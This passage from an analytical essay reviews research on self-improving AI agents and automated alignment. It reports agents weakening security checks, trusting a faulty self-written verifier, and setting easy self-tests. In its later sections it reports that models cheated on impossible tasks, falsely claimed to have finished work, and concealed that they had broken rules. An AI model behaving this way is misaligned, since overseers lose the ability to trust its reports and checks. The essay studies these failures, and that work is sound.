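Further training on harmless tasks may not remove unsafe behaviour. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can edit both a working agent and its own method of improvement. Some of the tasks involved websites with unverified security certificates, and the system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks. This continued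 even after more rounds of improvement on clean tasks, presumably because nothing in those tasks prompted the system to remove the instruction. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that reuse their own improved methods mostly measure capability, and focus less on whether the systems still obey constraints and accept human intervention.

### The verifier that was wrong 91 per cent of the time

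Later versions can also inherit a faulty check. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote control programs for simulated robots and saved useful code and notes for later sessions. In one part of the study, the agents had to decide for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded.

One agent, built on Claude Opus 5, wrote a program to check whether the robot had put an object in the right place. It tuned the program on 16 attempts. The object had not moved in any of the three failures, so the program had no example of an object that moved to the wrong place. The program then passed 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91 per cent of them. Because a pass ended the attempt, the robot stopped 637 times without trying to grasp the object again. The agent also saved the program's verdict as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

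That run succeeded on 4.6 per cent of its final tests, while two runs with the same set-up but without the faulty program scored 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. Three runs are too few to measure the damage precisely, especially since runs with identical set-ups elsewhere in the study differed by up to 20.9 percentage points. But this one fault clearly affected hundreds of later attempts and hid its own effects, whereas the opening calculation treats faults as independent.

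Inherited material can also help. On a difficult set of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9 per cent with no saved material, 42.4 per cent with its own, and 60.6 per cent with code and notes that Opus wrote. Outside material can therefore be better than what a system saves for itself, which is a reason to let people or other models review what it passes on.

A system that sets its own tests may also make them too easy. When Wang, Li and colleagues moved to real robots, six practice runs ended after ten successes in a row. Only one of the resulting programs then succeeded in all ten scenes that a person had arranged, and two succeeded in only four. The agents had reset the scenes themselves during practice and rarely created difficult ones. In a task that involved turning a T-shaped block, the block started more than 90 degrees out of position in only 10 of Opus's 64 practice attempts, but in 6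 of the person's 10 scenes.

### Does alignment training generalise?

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that good behaviour sometimes carries over to situations an AI's training did not include. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train them on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training models instead on cases very similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

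In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training has only narrow effects. Their experiments identify methods worth trying, but Lindsey's remark is probably a better guide to the results developers usually get.

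Both are about how one model behaves in new situations. Whether its successor will also behave well depends on how developers make it. If they train it from scratch, it does not inherit the old model's character, so they have to repeat the alignment training and check again that it worked. If the old model keeps retraining its own weights, its good behaviour has to survive that training, and Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments suggest that it may not.

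### Safe because it is limited

In October 2026, METR published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

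How long a finding of low risk stays valid depends on why the risk is low. If a bank's AI cannot guess the password for foreign transfers, the bank still does not know what a more capable AI would do with the password. If the bank had good evidence that the AI would leave the money alone even with the password, some of that evidence might apply to a successor with similar training. METR's judgment rests mainly on limits in capability, which self-improvement removes.

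This does not make the July assessment wrong. A developer can limit the claim to present models and repeat the assessment for each new one, as people who want to confine safety work to existing systems recommend. But METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so assessing a more dangerous model with the same methods might produce the same reassuring result. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

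Luo and colleagues propose a partial remedy for self-improving robots. Developers would record which version of each part a safety check covered and treat the check as out of date when that part changed. A new gripper, for example, would require new tests of how hard the robot may squeeze. They infer this advice from past failures and say that testing it over several generations is an open problem.

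### Letting AI do the later safety work

One proposal is for people to align a single capable AI and let it do the safety work on its successors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a version of this plan before criticising it:

1. People build AI agents that can do alignment experiments, and confirm that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they are not secretly pursuing a hidden goal.
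2. The agents help gather evidence that the next generation is safe, and do more of the research with each generation.
3. People hand over the main responsibility once the agents are better than they are at every relevant task.

Having each generation of AI align the next is attractive because no generation has to solve the whole problem. If each is only slightly more capable than the last, it may be able to do the research needed to align the next one. AI could also supply far more labour than human researchers as development speeds up. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that much of this research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of judging, though some of it may be especially hard to evaluate.

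There is now good evidence for the first part of the plan. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and sharing the results. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on several tests, so a method that closed 60 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour on two tests and none on a third scored 0, where an ordinary average would have given 40 per cent.

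The best methods reduced all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and kept their effect on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is more direct evidence of transfer between models than Kutasov and colleagues provide, though the training method transfers here, not the good behaviour itself. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck.

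A monitor found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the agents' 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others concealed that they had broken a rule. Cheating was relatively easy to catch because the agents were working on faults that people already knew how to measure.

### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the later stages of the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. People cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. No clear standard exists for such judgments, and people tend to make systematic mistakes in them. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but an error in alignment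 could lead people to release a dangerous AI before anyone found it.

The same difficulty arises when people combine evidence. Suppose five tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that all five share a flaw that makes them useless, the combined chance rises to about 5 per cent, or one in 20. Each test may look sound by itself, so a reviewer could check all five and still be far too confident.

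Human researchers face these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI will make them worse. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to share the same flaws. Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice. AI may make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might reveal the purpose of a secret test in the name of a file that the tested model can read. Eventually the arguments may become too hard for people to follow.

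Current models already misreport their work. According to figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch most of these errors today, but errors may be harder to catch in research that has no equivalent of a failed programming test.

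This argument limits how far the results of Chen and colleagues can be extended, but it does not conflict with them. They chose measurable faults partly because that work is safer to automate. Success at reducing known faults does not show that an agent can judge whether a more capable successor has unknown ones. Errors could also accumulate over generations. If each safety assessment has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous AI, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is about 18 per cent. After such a mistake, the next assessment would depend partly on the dangerous AI's work.

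Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on research that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to research they can't, but this relies on generalisation that nobody can test directly. They could also divide hard judgments into parts that people can check, but existing methods don't solve how to combine pieces of evidence that share flaws. Using models from several companies might make the errors less alike, but those models are trained on much of the same text.

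Conitzer's objection to handing over all the work applies to the last step of the plan. He argues that once people stop taking part, the combined system either is or is not aligned with humanity, and nothing they do later can change that. He considers one exception, an AI that consults faithful simulations of people. But a simulation that was not fully faithful would rely on the AI's own model of people, which is part of what its makers were trying to get right.

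He also points out that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. Researchers who had handed over the work before then would have had to hope that the AI noticed these failures and regarded them as failures. His objection applies much less to the early stages of the plan, in which people still set the targets and judge the results. It is also weaker if the AI remains teachable after the handover, because people could still correct it. But they would first have to notice that something was wrong, while relying on research they might no longer understand.
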